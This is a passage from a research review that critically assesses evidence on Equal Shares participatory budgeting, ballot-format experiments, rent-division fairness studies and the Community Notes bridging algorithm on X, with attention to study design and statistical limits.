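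The supplement offers some support for this explanation. In the exit survey, people first chose based on the outcomes alone, then chose again with an explanation of each method. The explanations made no significant difference. Pournaras and colleagues conclude that the outcomes are enough for people to decide. But respondents had just given an answer, and most people don't like to contradict themselves. They had also had months to read the city's explanations. The test would have been better if a random half of respondents had seen the explanations from the start.

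People who stayed with the greedy method found Equal Shares about as complex after the explanation as before it. City staff reached a similar view. Odermatt and colleagues write that the mechanism was not easy to explain or understand, and that anyone repeating the process must make sure that both proposers and voters can follow it.

People also rated how much they wanted the city to use Equal Shares again, and the average was 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10. The report describes this as a majority in favour, although an average cannot show how many people were in favour. The score is clearly positive but sounds much milder than 80% or 89%, partly because of the form of the question. Someone who slightly prefers Equal Shares adds as much to the 80% as someone who is delighted with it, but might choose only a 6 on a ten-point scale.

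A city deciding whether to keep the rule should probably give more weight to the 6.49, because it measures support for using Equal Shares in a future vote rather than for one appealing list. Support that depends on the list may fall next time if the rule rejects a project that matters to more people than the bees did.

### What the city got for its money

The deadline for carrying out the 17 winning projects was the end of 2024. By then, nine were finished, five had received an extension, and the organisers had abandoned three.

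The finished projects, which include the film nights, a boules court, open football sessions and a shared wardrobe, cost about CHF 28,800 in total. Two of the five projects with extensions had already taken place once. The organisers of one, a communal long table, planned to repeat it because of bad weather in 2024. The other, Pfasyl Aargau, had been short of staff. The remaining three were two gardens and the remembrance project.

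The abandoned projects were a set of public bicycle pumps, a field for growing food and a hedge meant to create usable public space. The pumps and the hedge were not feasible within their budgets, and nobody found a suitable plot for the field. The three projects had been awarded CHF 8,600 in total, or 17% of the money won. Residents may still get the pumps, because the city planned to provide them itself.

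These failures reflect problems with the feasibility check more than with Equal Shares. Odermatt and colleagues recommend settling land ownership, maintenance and technical questions before the next vote. Equal Shares may still have contributed, because it selected many small projects that residents had to carry out themselves, often with help from several city departments. The seven larger projects that the greedy rule would have selected might have needed less coordination, or one failure among them might have wasted far more money. It is impossible to tell from Aarau, because the projects that would have won only under the greedy rule were never built.

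The city also surveyed the people who had proposed ideas. About 94% were positive about the idea phase, but only 62% were positive about the vote. Another 13% were negative about the vote, and the rest had mixed views or gave no answer. The percentages fit a group of just 16 people, so each person accounts for about six points. Proposers are useful to survey because they have more at stake than most voters, but 16 people are too few to compare proposers whose ideas won with those whose ideas lost.

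The city spent more on running the process than on the projects. By January 2025, it had spent CHF 59,247 on top of the project money, mainly on outside support and communication. That excludes staff time, equivalent to 50 to 70% of a full-time job during the busiest eight months. Some of the work was for the research, including weekly meetings with the universities and two large surveys, and a second edition would not have to introduce the idea from scratch. Overhead would also be a smaller share of a larger budget, since most of it pays for things like flyers and a website, which cost the same however much money is being allocated.

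### Winterthur's culture committee

The Swiss city of Winterthur has since tried Equal Shares with a much larger budget and far fewer voters. Its Kultur Komitee, set up by a private foundation in 2021, brings together around 40 residents chosen by lottery each year to fund cultural projects. In 2025, as *Komitee Equal Shares* describes, 38 members considered 121 proposals and divided CHF 378,901 among 43 of them.

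Before voting, the members agreed on eight "impact fields", aims they wanted the money to serve, such as inclusion or creativity, and decided how much weight each should have. Groups then discussed the proposals from the point of view of each field, after which every member distributed points individually. The algorithm gave notional money to both the members and the fields. A project won if the members and fields supporting it could together afford it, and a "voting receipt" showed how much had come from each.

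This setting is more promising than Aarau for finding out whether people can understand Equal Shares. The members spent several sessions on the task, helped design the procedure and could inspect the results on the day of the decision. With receipts, a member can trace where her share of the money went. A researcher can test her understanding by asking her to explain why a particular project lost, which would be a much better measure than asking whether she feels she understands.

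But as evidence of legitimacy, it has some of the same problems. One of the two researchers works for the foundation that funds the committee, and the other was on the Aarau team. Members who helped create the procedure may be inclined to approve of it. With 38 people, one changed answer moves a percentage by almost three points. Earlier committees could serve as a comparison if they had answered the same questions, although their members and proposals would also have differed.

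The two cities also differ in who loses. In Aarau, a voter's share was CHF 29, and the supporters of a failed project had at least taken part in the vote. In Winterthur, each committee member had the equivalent of almost CHF 10,000 to give away, but the people with the most to lose were the applicants behind the 78 rejected proposals. Researchers would have to send those applicants the receipts and ask whether they accept the decision, because asking committee members whether the process was fair would not show this.

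## Experiments that vary the ballot or the rule

The Aarau vote did not compare groups using different procedures, but researchers can make that comparison in a hypothetical vote. They choose the projects, randomly assign ballot types to participants, and calculate as many alternative outcomes as they like. The drawback is that the winning projects are not carried out, so participants are not affected by the result.

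### Six ballots for an invented city

For *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) recruited just over 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each person voted in one of four budget elections for an invented city, using one of six types of ballot, assigned at random. Each of the 24 combinations had about 75 participants. The researchers took the projects and costs from real budget votes and gave every participant a random home on a city map, since people may prefer a library near where they live.

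The six ballots asked people to do the following:

- approve up to a fixed number of projects (k-approval)
- approve every project worth at least a stated amount to them (threshold approval)
- choose projects whose total cost fits the budget (knapsack voting)
- rank the projects by value
- rank the projects by value for money
- divide 100 points among the projects

Participants learned and completed the k-approval ballot fastest. Ranking by value for money took the longest at every stage. On a five-point scale, participants rated k-approval as significantly easier than every other format except points. They also rated it as significantly better for expressing their preferences than points, threshold approval or ranking by value for money.

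The approval ballot's lead over the points ballot is odd, because points contain more information. If a voter gives a park 60 points and a bus shelter 40, you can tell that she would approve both, but her approvals alone would not show that she prefers the park. Each participant had used only one format, so none could compare them. The researchers suspect that some people confused how expressive a ballot was with how easy it was to use.

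Participants also answered simple questions about the vote they had just cast and earned a bonus for correct answers. On average, only 58 of the 75 people in each group passed. The researchers calculated outcomes using only the ballots of those who passed. This slightly weakens the random assignment because more people failed with some formats than with others, so those who passed on a hard ballot may be more careful voters than those who passed on an easy one.

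*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, by Joshua Yang and colleagues, describes an experiment with 180 students in Zurich that was much less favourable to approval voting. Early results from the experiment had influenced Aarau's choice of ballot. Each student voted on the same 24 projects using six ballot formats, then ranked the formats by how strongly they would recommend them to a city.

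| Order of use | Ballot | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select any number of projects | 4.93 |
| 2 | Select five | 3.93 |
| 3 | Distribute five points | 4.38 |
| 4 | Distribute ten points | 3.11 |
| 5 | Select five and rank them | 2.31 |
| 6 | Select five and distribute ten points among them | 2.36 |

These students could compare the formats, but they all used them in the same order, and the later formats almost always did better. By the fifth ballot, a student knew the projects well and had already decided which five she liked, so she may have found that ballot clear because of practice rather than its format. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order may have biased the answers. Randomizing the order would not have reduced the sample size, but they feared it would confuse people.

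A city that wants to know which ballot its residents would prefer can therefore draw on two experiments with opposite weaknesses. I would trust the American one more on how long a ballot takes, but I wouldn't trust either very much on which ballot people find most expressive.

### Stability and cheap projects

Fairstein and colleagues also calculated which projects the greedy rule and Equal Shares would have funded. This part of the study is a recount, because they did not assign participants to a rule or show them a result. But they did randomly assign participants to ballot formats, which makes the comparison between formats cleaner than in most recounts.

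They drew 40 ballots at random from each combination of election and format, found the winners under both rules, and repeated this 200 times. A rule is stable in their sense if the same projects keep winning, whichever ballot people use and whichever people vote. They measured the effect of turnout with entropy. A project that wins in a fraction f of the repetitions scores

−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f),

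and the measure is the average score over all projects. A project that always wins or never wins scores 0, one that wins half the time scores 1, and one that wins 90% of the time scores 0.47. Lower scores mean a more stable outcome.

Equal Shares was much more stable than the greedy rule. Under Equal Shares, most projects won with every ballot format or with none, and the winners rarely changed when different people voted. The greedy rule's winners depended on both the ballot format and who voted, though with knapsack ballots it was nearly as resistant to changes in turnout as Equal Shares in two of the four elections. The researchers conclude that a city using Equal Shares could choose almost any reasonable ballot without fear of distorting the outcome.

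Much of this stability may come from the projects' costs. The version of Equal Shares in the experiment favours projects with a low cost per unit of support, and costs stay the same whatever the ballot. In one of the elections, bus-arrival screens cost 24,000 and a public toilet cost 320,000. If all 58 voters approved the toilet and only five approved the screens, the screens would still cost less per supporter (4,800 against about 5,500). The six cheapest projects in that election cost 386,000 together, and adding the seventh would exceed the budget of 500,000. A rule that ignored the ballots and funded the cheapest projects would therefore choose those six every time and get a perfect score for stability.

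The researchers noticed that Equal Shares rarely funded expensive projects and suspected that their measure of satisfaction was responsible. Yang and colleagues followed this up by using the Zurich ballots to compare each version of Equal Shares with a greedy rule that treats cost in the same way, and the difference in stability largely disappeared. The finding is rough because they judged this from charts of the winning projects, but it agrees with the Polish recounts, in which a cost-aware greedy rule achieved much of what Equal Shares did.

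The share of voters who supported no winning project follows the same pattern. With a budget of CHF 10,000, 54.4% of the students were in this position under the usual greedy rule. The share fell to 36.7% under both versions of Equal Shares and under a greedy rule that ranks projects by votes per franc.

The turnout result is also hard to apply to a city. With 40 voters, random error in a project's share of the vote can easily be 8 percentage points, enough to reorder many projects. With 4,000 voters it would be less than 1 point, so the greedy rule would also be fairly stable if a random half of them didn't vote. The more serious problem is that nonvoters in a real vote differ from voters, and Fairstein and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not cover this.

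### Ballots on the Stanford platform

Some ballot comparisons come from real budget votes. Organisers have used Stanford University's voting website in more than 150 participatory budgeting processes, and most of the voters had a real interest in the result. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) published anonymised ballots from these processes. The primary ballot in each process was k-approval, a ranking of a fixed number of projects, or knapsack. Some voters also voted on the same projects with a different type of ballot.

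Each pair of ballots comes from the same voter, so differences in projects or residents cannot explain a difference between the two ballots. Such differences could explain why voters in a city with knapsack ballots choose cheaper projects than voters in a city with k-approval.

The ballot format is likely to matter because it affects whether voters have to consider cost. On a k-approval ballot, a new bridge and a bench each use up one choice, so voters have no reason to consider what they cost. On a knapsack ballot, the bridge might use up the whole budget. In the ten-voter town, a voter with a knapsack ballot could choose A and B but not all three projects.

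Gelauff and Goel found that the voting method affected the cost of the projects people selected, in total and for individual voters. The effect came partly from the limits built into each method and partly from those enforced by the website. They also found that ranking a fixed number of projects could replace knapsack voting on paper ballots, where no software can add up the costs.

This is better evidence about real voters than the Mechanical Turk experiment, but those who filled in a second ballot may have been more interested than those who did not. They had also just made up their minds, and someone who has chosen a playground on one ballot will probably look for it on the next. If only the primary ballot counted towards the result, as its name suggests, the second vote was hypothetical.

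Experience in other cities suggests that small interface details matter. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports that Boston used knapsack voting as the official ballot in its 2016 youth budget vote. Lausanne tried it in 2022, but very few residents managed to choose projects totalling close to the CHF 175,000 limit. The next year, the city removed the knapsack instructions and asked residents to choose at least three projects.

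The mental effort a task requires depends on how researchers present it. The knapsack study had people compare the value for money of two projects at a time, and found this less demanding than the other formats. Fairstein and colleagues later had people rank the whole list by value for money, and found this by far the most demanding format.

### Two lists of winners in Zurich

In the Zurich experiment, the researchers also asked the students for their opinions of the outcomes. After voting, the students saw two lists of winners, labelled A and B, for the same fictional budget of CHF 60,000. List A came from the greedy rule and list B from Equal Shares. The researchers generated both lists from simulated voters rather than the students' own votes.

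In one version, the greedy rule funded nine projects and Equal Shares funded eleven. Seven projects were on both lists. Greedy spent the remaining CHF 20,000 on car sharing and night buses, while Equal Shares spent it on bike lanes, safe bike paths, bird houses and a closet for swapping old things. The lists also named each project's district, so students could see that greedy had funded nothing in the east of the city and Equal Shares had funded two projects there.

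Everyone rated both lists on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column shows the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| | Greedy | Equal Shares | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.83 | 3.44 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 2.99 | 3.61 | 0.65 |
| Fairness after an explanation | 2.97 | 3.93 | 1.03 |

These differences are fairly large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the students compared two lists side by side, as in Aarau's exit survey, while residents of a city usually see only the list that won. A student who had seen greedy's nine projects alone might not have noticed that the east was missing. Showing each list to a random half of the students would have tested this.

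The researchers did randomise the explanations. One group learned how each rule works, a second saw how much money different voters had won, and a third saw how much each district and type of project had received. The fairness rating of Equal Shares rose by 0.49 points in the first group, 0.17 in the second and 0.33 in the third. Greedy's rating fell in the third group, which saw how unevenly it had spread the money.

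All three groups received some explanation between the two ratings, so part of the rise may come from asking people twice. The difference between the groups is more reliable and suggests that explanations can affect opinions of the rule, although they made no significant difference in Aarau. Trust also rose, but it is hard to say by how much because the researchers changed the labels on the answer scale between the two questions.

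Understanding was no better than in Aarau. Of those who had just read how the rules work, 87% said they understood the greedy rule "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 49% for Equal Shares.

### Personal gain and perceived fairness

Yang and colleagues then looked at whether students rated a list higher when it included more of the projects they had chosen. The table shows the correlations for two of the ballot formats. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

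| Correlation with personal gain | Greedy | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, select five | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Satisfaction, distribute ten points | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Fairness, select five | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Fairness, distribute ten points | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Under both rules, students were more satisfied when they got more of what they wanted. Under greedy, students who gained more also thought the outcome was fairer, and this correlation was statistically significant with every ballot format. It was not significant with any format under Equal Shares. The paper concludes that students tended to rate Equal Shares as fair "independent of their personal utility". If so, the rule might help losers accept a decision.

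The data do not support such a strong conclusion. When a correlation is not statistically significant, the true correlation may be zero or may be too small for the study to detect. With 180 people, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.13 to 0.17 for the correlation of 0.02, and about −0.05 to 0.24 for the correlation of 0.10. The upper end of the second interval is just below the 0.25 for greedy. If the true correlation were 0.10, a study of this size would find no significant correlation about three times in four.

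Showing that the two rules differ requires testing the difference between their correlations. A rough test that treats the correlations as coming from separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the select-five ballots and about 0.15 for the ten-point ballots, neither of which meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The same students rated both lists, so a proper test would need their individual answers and could give a stronger or weaker result. All six ballot formats point in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than six separate studies would be because they reuse the same 180 people and the same fairness ratings.

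Equal Shares itself may also lower the correlation. It is meant to give people more equal results, and when gains vary less, they explain less of the variation in fairness ratings. Suppose that each extra winning project raises a student's fairness rating by 0.2 points under both rules, and that all other influences on the rating have a standard deviation of 1. If the number of winning projects has a standard deviation of 1 under greedy and 0.5 under Equal Shares, the correlations will be about 0.20 and 0.10, even though students care equally about their own projects under both rules. Comparing the slopes, in rating points per winning project, would avoid this problem.

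### The planned test of majorities and minorities

The researchers' preregistered plan for the experiment included a better test of how losers see each rule. In a first round, students would imagine living in a city with three districts that had 10%, 30% and 60% of the population. The researchers would randomly assign each student to one of four settings that varied the population distribution, so that some students belonged to a majority and others to a minority. The students would then rate the greedy and Equal Shares outcomes for legitimacy.

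The published paper mentions this stage only as a tutorial and reports no comparison between majority and minority. The reason may be mundane, such as students misunderstanding the scenario. But even a finding of no difference would have been worth reporting, because this was the only part of the experiment in which chance determined who was likely to lose.

In the published analysis, a student's gain depends on her tastes. A student who likes small neighbourhood projects may gain more from Equal Shares than one who prefers large projects, and may also be more likely to consider it fair to spread money around. Randomly placing students in a minority would have separated the effect of losing from the effect of liking particular kinds of projects.

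### Judging one's own rent

Researchers can also ask people about a decision they have actually faced. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) reports that Spliddit, a non-profit website for dividing things fairly, ran from 2014 to 2022. One of its tools assigned rooms to flatmates and divided the rent. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) explains that each person entered a value for every room, with the values adding up to the total rent. The site then found an envy-free division, in which everyone prefers their own room at its price to any other room at its price.

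Most flats have many envy-free ways to divide the rooms and rent. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat that costs 1,000. Ana values the large room at 700 and the small one at 300, while Ben values both at 500. Ana should get the large room, and any price for it between 500 and 700 is envy-free. At 500, Ana pays 200 less than her room is worth to her, and Ben pays exactly what his is worth to him. At 700, Ben pays 200 less and Ana pays exactly what hers is worth. At 600, both pay 100 less. Most people would probably call 600 the fairest price, but envy-freeness alone is not a reason to choose it over the others.

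Researchers therefore have to ask people which of these divisions seems fair. Gal and colleagues, who designed the site's rent algorithm, asked people who had divided their own rent there to judge alternative divisions. These people knew the rooms, their flatmates and how hard it would be to pay an extra 100 a month, whereas the students in Zurich had to imagine how much they would miss a night bus service.

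The alternative was still imaginary. A tenant who has lived with one division for months may have grown used to it, or may not want to reopen an argument with her flatmates. People whose arrangement went badly may also be harder to reach or less willing to answer.

*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) takes the more common approach of recruiting participants online and giving them an imaginary scenario, in this case pirates dividing treasure. Its most useful idea for civic algorithms is to measure perceived fairness in two ways, by asking some participants whether their share was acceptable and others whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. A person might call her share acceptable out of politeness and still want to swap.

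A budget vote has no shares to swap, but a survey could ask losing voters to make a similar choice between accepting the result and paying a small amount to have the votes counted again under the other rule.

### When losing costs nothing

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an American experiment on people who are on the losing side of a decision. The researchers asked 181 people recruited online for their views on workplace policies, such as a higher minimum wage, and then showed all of them decisions that went against those views. They randomly varied whether people first discussed their own experiences with an AI interviewer, and whether they could explore a display of other people's predicted opinions, with recordings of those people talking about their lives.

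People who used the display found the decisions more legitimate and trusted them more, but the display did not consistently make them more willing to engage with people who disagreed. The experiment had about 45 people in each of the four combinations, which was too few to show much about how the display and the interview work together.

Losers' opinions of a decision changed because they learned more about the other people involved, even though the rule stayed the same. Aarau's publicity for its new rule could have changed opinions in a similar way, so an experiment on Equal Shares would have to give the group using the greedy rule equally good publicity.

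The decision in this experiment also had no effect on anyone's wages, so the losers gave up nothing by accepting it. The same is true of the invented budgets. A Zurich student who wanted night buses could call the other list fair without any change to the actual bus service. Hypothetical votes therefore probably make losers look more accepting than they would be in real life. It is less clear whether this distorts a comparison between two rules, because acceptance of both may rise by a similar amount.

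Yang and colleagues tried to give students a real stake by paying them up to CHF 20, depending on how well their chosen projects did. That is not much less than the CHF 29 each Aarau voter could spend on public projects, and students could keep the money. But the payment may reward people for choosing projects that look likely to win. It also replaces what makes a public decision hard to accept, such as losing a project someone spent months promoting, with a small loss of cash.

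There is some evidence that the students took the exercise seriously. When they could select five projects, the median student chose 40% of them from the district she identified with, compared with 25% if location had made no difference. With ten points to distribute, the figure was 50%. The students apparently had local preferences. It is less certain that Mechanical Turk workers did when they were given random addresses in a fictional city.

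A city could randomly assign voting rules in real votes at little extra cost. Warsaw could draw lots to decide which of its district votes use Equal Shares that year, then ask voters in all the districts the same survey questions. Researchers have already randomised how whole villages choose public projects, for example in Indonesia. Because Warsaw has few districts, only a large effect would be clear after one year, but the city repeats the vote and could draw lots again.

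## Community Notes: testing an algorithm on a live platform

X, a private company, runs Community Notes. It decides who can contribute, how the scoring program works and where notes appear, and it could shut the system down at any time. The system is included here because it uses a bridging rule to decide whether to show a note, based on ratings from a large public. X also publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can test the system on hundreds of thousands of posts.

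Twitter (now X) began piloting Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors rate notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Early in the pilot, a note succeeded if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. Under that rule, a large enough group of like-minded contributors could make a note succeed on its own, and the company replaced the rule on 28 February 2022.

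### How the rule scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, all of them then at Twitter, describe the replacement. With 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, the program predicts the rating that person u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is the note's own effect. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The program receives no information about anyone's politics and estimates all these numbers at once by finding the values that best reproduce the ratings.

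The decision depends only on iₙ, the note's effect. The platform shows a note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it not helpful if iₙ is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

The fitting also penalises large values, five times more heavily for μ, iᵤ and iₙ than for the viewpoint terms. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as possible, and a note gets a high effect of its own (iₙ) only if people with different viewpoints rated it helpful.

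Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Eighteen raters are at +1 on the viewpoint scale and two are at −1. The general mean and the rater effect add up to 0.3 for everyone.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the 18 | Helpful ratings from the 2 | Helpful overall | Note effect | 84% rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18 | 0 | 90% | 0.17 | shown | waits |
| Q | 14 | 2 | 80% | 0.42 | waits | shown |

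The note effects use the published penalties and hold the raters' numbers fixed, whereas the real program fits all the values at once. The two rules make opposite choices, although P has more support overall. Unlike Polis, which sorts people into groups, this program places them on a continuous scale.

Before fitting the model, the program drops notes with fewer than five ratings and people who have rated fewer than ten notes. It then fits the model twice. Between the two fits, it removes raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, as well as people whose own notes scored poorly. In 2022 these filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. The rule therefore measures agreement among people who had already shown some tendency to side with the eventual result.

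X has since added scoring models for notes that the original model does not handle well, though in April 2023 the original still decided 93.6% of notes. X also stops rescoring most notes after 14 days. According to X's 2026 documentation, the viewpoint scale still has only one dimension, to avoid overfitting. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that this choice determines how many kinds of disagreement the rule can detect. If raters split over something unrelated to the main divide, such as trust in a particular technology, the program may treat one side's support as broad agreement.

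### Twitter's own experiments

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in a survey and then on the live platform. In the April 2022 survey, they showed Twitter users potentially misleading posts, and a randomly chosen group also saw a note with each post. People who saw the note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate group that rated the notes, 64% found them at least somewhat helpful. The share was 78% among Democrats and 48% among Republicans.

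The survey also asked whether the post was accurate, and the notes made no significant difference to the answers. The researchers suspect that people accept the correction but still feel that the post expresses some larger truth. An evaluator who had asked only about accuracy would have concluded that the notes failed.

The live test ran from July to September 2022, before the general public could see notes. Twitter made 20% of its American users eligible to see them and compared these users with a control group. In the busiest two weeks, eligible users retweeted posts with notes on 0.30% of views, compared with 0.42% for the control group. Over three two-week periods, notes cut retweets per view by 28 to 30% and likes by 28 to 34%.

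This is the best evidence in the report so far that a deployed system changes behaviour, because the users were chosen at random and were using Twitter as usual. But the company ran the test itself and counted only what people did when they saw a post with a note. If most people see a post before its note appears, a 30% drop among those who see it later makes little difference to its total spread.

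### The roll-out and the timing of notes

Twitter opened the notes to all American users on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, used these dates to test whether the roll-out affected total engagement. They collected 30,267 English posts that contributors had written notes on, and compared allegedly misleading posts whose notes reached helpful status with those whose notes did not.

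After the American launch, posts with a helpful note got 35.5% fewer retweets relative to the others, which looks like success. But the researchers also checked a group of posts that contributors had called *not* misleading. Twitter never showed notes on these, so notes could not have discouraged anyone from sharing them, yet their retweets fell by 39.5% by the same measure. When the researchers compared the posts with notes directly with this group, the effect was no longer significant. Something else had probably changed on the platform that autumn. (Elon Musk bought it in October.)

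The direct comparison found 17% fewer retweets, and the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from 41% fewer to 17% more. This result does not show that notes had no effect, because the data are also consistent with a moderate effect.

The researchers also compared posts whose notes scored just above 0.40 with posts whose notes scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, except that only posts in the first group display a note. Again, the researchers found no clear reduction.

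Both analyses used each post's total retweets and likes, including those from before the note appeared. After the American launch, notes took an average of 2.85 days to appear, and after the global launch they took 2.23 days. A typical tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes, and no note in the data appeared faster than that.

Later researchers got around this by tracking posts over time. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) recorded reposts every 15 minutes and matched posts that displayed a note with similar posts that did not. Notes reduced subsequent reposts by 61.2% on average. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth, and was smaller for political posts and for accounts with many followers. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion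 of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) also found that posts received significantly fewer reposts, likes, replies and views once a note was attached, and that they travelled through the network by different paths.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), which reviews this literature, calls it curious that the same researchers have reported both a 61% reduction and no effect. The two results are compatible because they measure different things:

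| Measure | Effect of notes |
|---|---|
| Retweets per view, Twitter's randomised test | 28 to 30% fewer |
| Total retweets after the American launch, against posts called not misleading | 17% fewer (41% fewer to 17% more) |
| Reposts after the note appears | 61.2% fewer |
| All reposts in a post's first 36 hours, if it displayed a note | 14.9% fewer |
| The same, if every note had appeared two hours after the post | 52.3% fewer |

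In the 2026 data, the median helpful note took 18.1 hours to appear, while posts took an average of 6.25 hours to reach half of their 36-hour repost total. This delay is why a 61.2% reduction shrinks to 14.9%. The roll-out study's uncertain estimate of 17% is close to this figure, but the two cover different periods and the match may be a coincidence.

The 61.2% is also about twice the effect in Twitter's test. One likely reason is that preventing a repost also prevents the views and reposts that would have followed, which a rate per view does not count. In Twitter's test, most users couldn't see the notes and kept sharing the posts as before.

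*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that only about 13% of posts with at least one note ever display one. If posts with and without displayed notes spread equally far, a 14.9% reduction in reposts for that 13% means about 2% fewer reposts across all the posts that contributors wrote notes on. Some of those posts were not misleading, so a low figure is partly appropriate. But the calculation also leaves out misleading posts that nobody wrote a note on.

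Notes seem to affect the users they correct mainly in the short run. Chuai and colleagues (2026) found that a note raised the odds of a user deleting the post by 94.3%. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) casts doubt on whether users learn anything from the correction.

### Whether the notes are accurate

A note that discourages sharing is beneficial only if it is accurate. The bridging rule measures agreement between camps rather than accuracy, so a false note can pass if both camps hold the same false belief.

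The first check on accuracy was a by-product of the Twitter survey. To avoid misinforming anyone, its researchers removed notes with factual errors before the survey began. In April 2022 they started with 103 notes that scored at least 0.30 and excluded 54 for other reasons, such as a deleted post. Three of the remaining 49, or 6%, had factual errors on matters of broad public interest. Some of the 49 scored below the 0.40 needed for display, so the error rate among displayed notes could well have been lower. The 26% effect therefore comes from notes that staff had already screened for factual errors.

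*Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites emerging research by Allen and others suggesting that helpful notes tend to be accurate in at least some domains. This is encouraging, but anyone relying on it needs to know which domains, because contributors can check a note about a vaccine trial or a doctored photo against a source, while a note about what a politician meant is much harder to check.

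Researchers can also use simulations in which they decide beforehand how helpful each note is. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that when 2,000 simulated people each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm wrongly suppressed only about 1% of the helpful ones. In larger simulations with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, it wrongly suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes under every condition tested. This fits the low share of notes that appear in practice, but the result depends on the simulated raters behaving like real ones.

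*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) instead used the real ratings and X's own scoring program, and recalculated every note's status after removing some of the most active raters. Removing the 10,000 most active raters changed many outcomes, especially which notes counted as not helpful. This small group's large influence could be a weakness of the bridging rule, or it could simply result from a few people supplying a large part of the ratings. A recount under the 84% rule with the same people removed would have helped to tell which.

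Meta has copied the system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and, like X, uses a bridging algorithm. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes people's ratings as one clue to whether they have different views. Most of what outsiders know still comes from X, because it publishes its code and data. The percentages in the table above may not hold on Facebook, where posts spread differently and other people write the notes.

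### Testing the notes or testing the rule

Almost all of this research compares posts that display a note with posts that don't. This tests the system's output and shows that a short correction under a post works, but the correction might work just as well if an editor or a simple majority of raters had picked it. *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with claims about homelessness, found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones. To test the aggregation rule, researchers have to keep the notes and raters the same and change only the method for turning ratings into a decision.

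Three studies come closer to this. In the earliest, the December 2021 wave of the Twitter survey, Wojcik and colleagues compared several rules on 38 notes. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging rule were 41% less likely to agree with the post, and those who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely.

The detailed results support bridging less convincingly than that finding seems to. The first two rows below are the paper's unweighted regression results, and the others are its weighted estimates.

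| | 84% rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the post, without seeing a note | 23% | 32% |
| Agreed with the post, after seeing a note | 20% | 21% |
| Democrats who found the note helpful | 71% (±3) | 75% (±6) |
| Republicans who found the note helpful | 35% (±6) | 47% (±12) |

About a fifth of the people who saw a note still agreed with the post, whichever rule had chosen the note. The bridging rule had an advantage because more of the people who saw no note believed the posts in its set, so there was more belief for its notes to correct. The two rules picked notes on different posts, so the survey can't show whether the advantage came from better notes or more believable posts.

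The bridging rule's set of notes was also very small. It accounts for 1,081 of the 4,512 responses, or about nine of the 38 notes if responses were spread evenly. At least 596 of those 1,081 responses concern notes that the 84% rule also chose. The gap among Republicans is the most interesting result, because a bridging rule should help most with the camp that has fewer raters, but with margins of 6 and 12 points it could easily be due to chance.

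Twitter then chose the bridging rule partly because it had done best in this survey, and a test usually overstates how well its top performer works. In the next wave, the rule's effect fell from 41% to 26%, though part of the drop may have come from including notes with lower scores. The new wave contained only notes chosen by the bridging rule, so the company never repeated the comparison.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) applied a simple majority vote to the ratings of 1,670 notes that X had classified as helpful or not helpful. The majority agreed with X's decision in 99.1% of cases, which seems to contradict the earlier result and might suggest that X's more complex algorithm is unnecessary.

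But the sample has no undecided notes, where the rules should differ most. Note P in the example above has 90% support and would win any majority vote, but it could not have been in the sample because the bridging rule leaves it undecided. The replay shows that when the bridging rule reaches a decision, a majority usually agrees with it. The bridging rule differs from a majority vote in which notes it holds back, so a fair comparison would require asking outsiders whether those notes deserved to appear.

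Bertani and colleagues studied the February 2022 switch. They compared the eight months before it with the seven months after, and had outsiders judge 80 notes from each period. The average rating rose from 15.5 to 28.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study with this many notes would miss a true difference of that size about two times in three.

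The larger problem is that the researchers drew the notes at random, regardless of whether either rule would have shown them. The comparison can therefore show whether contributors wrote better notes after the switch, but not whether the new rule selected better ones.

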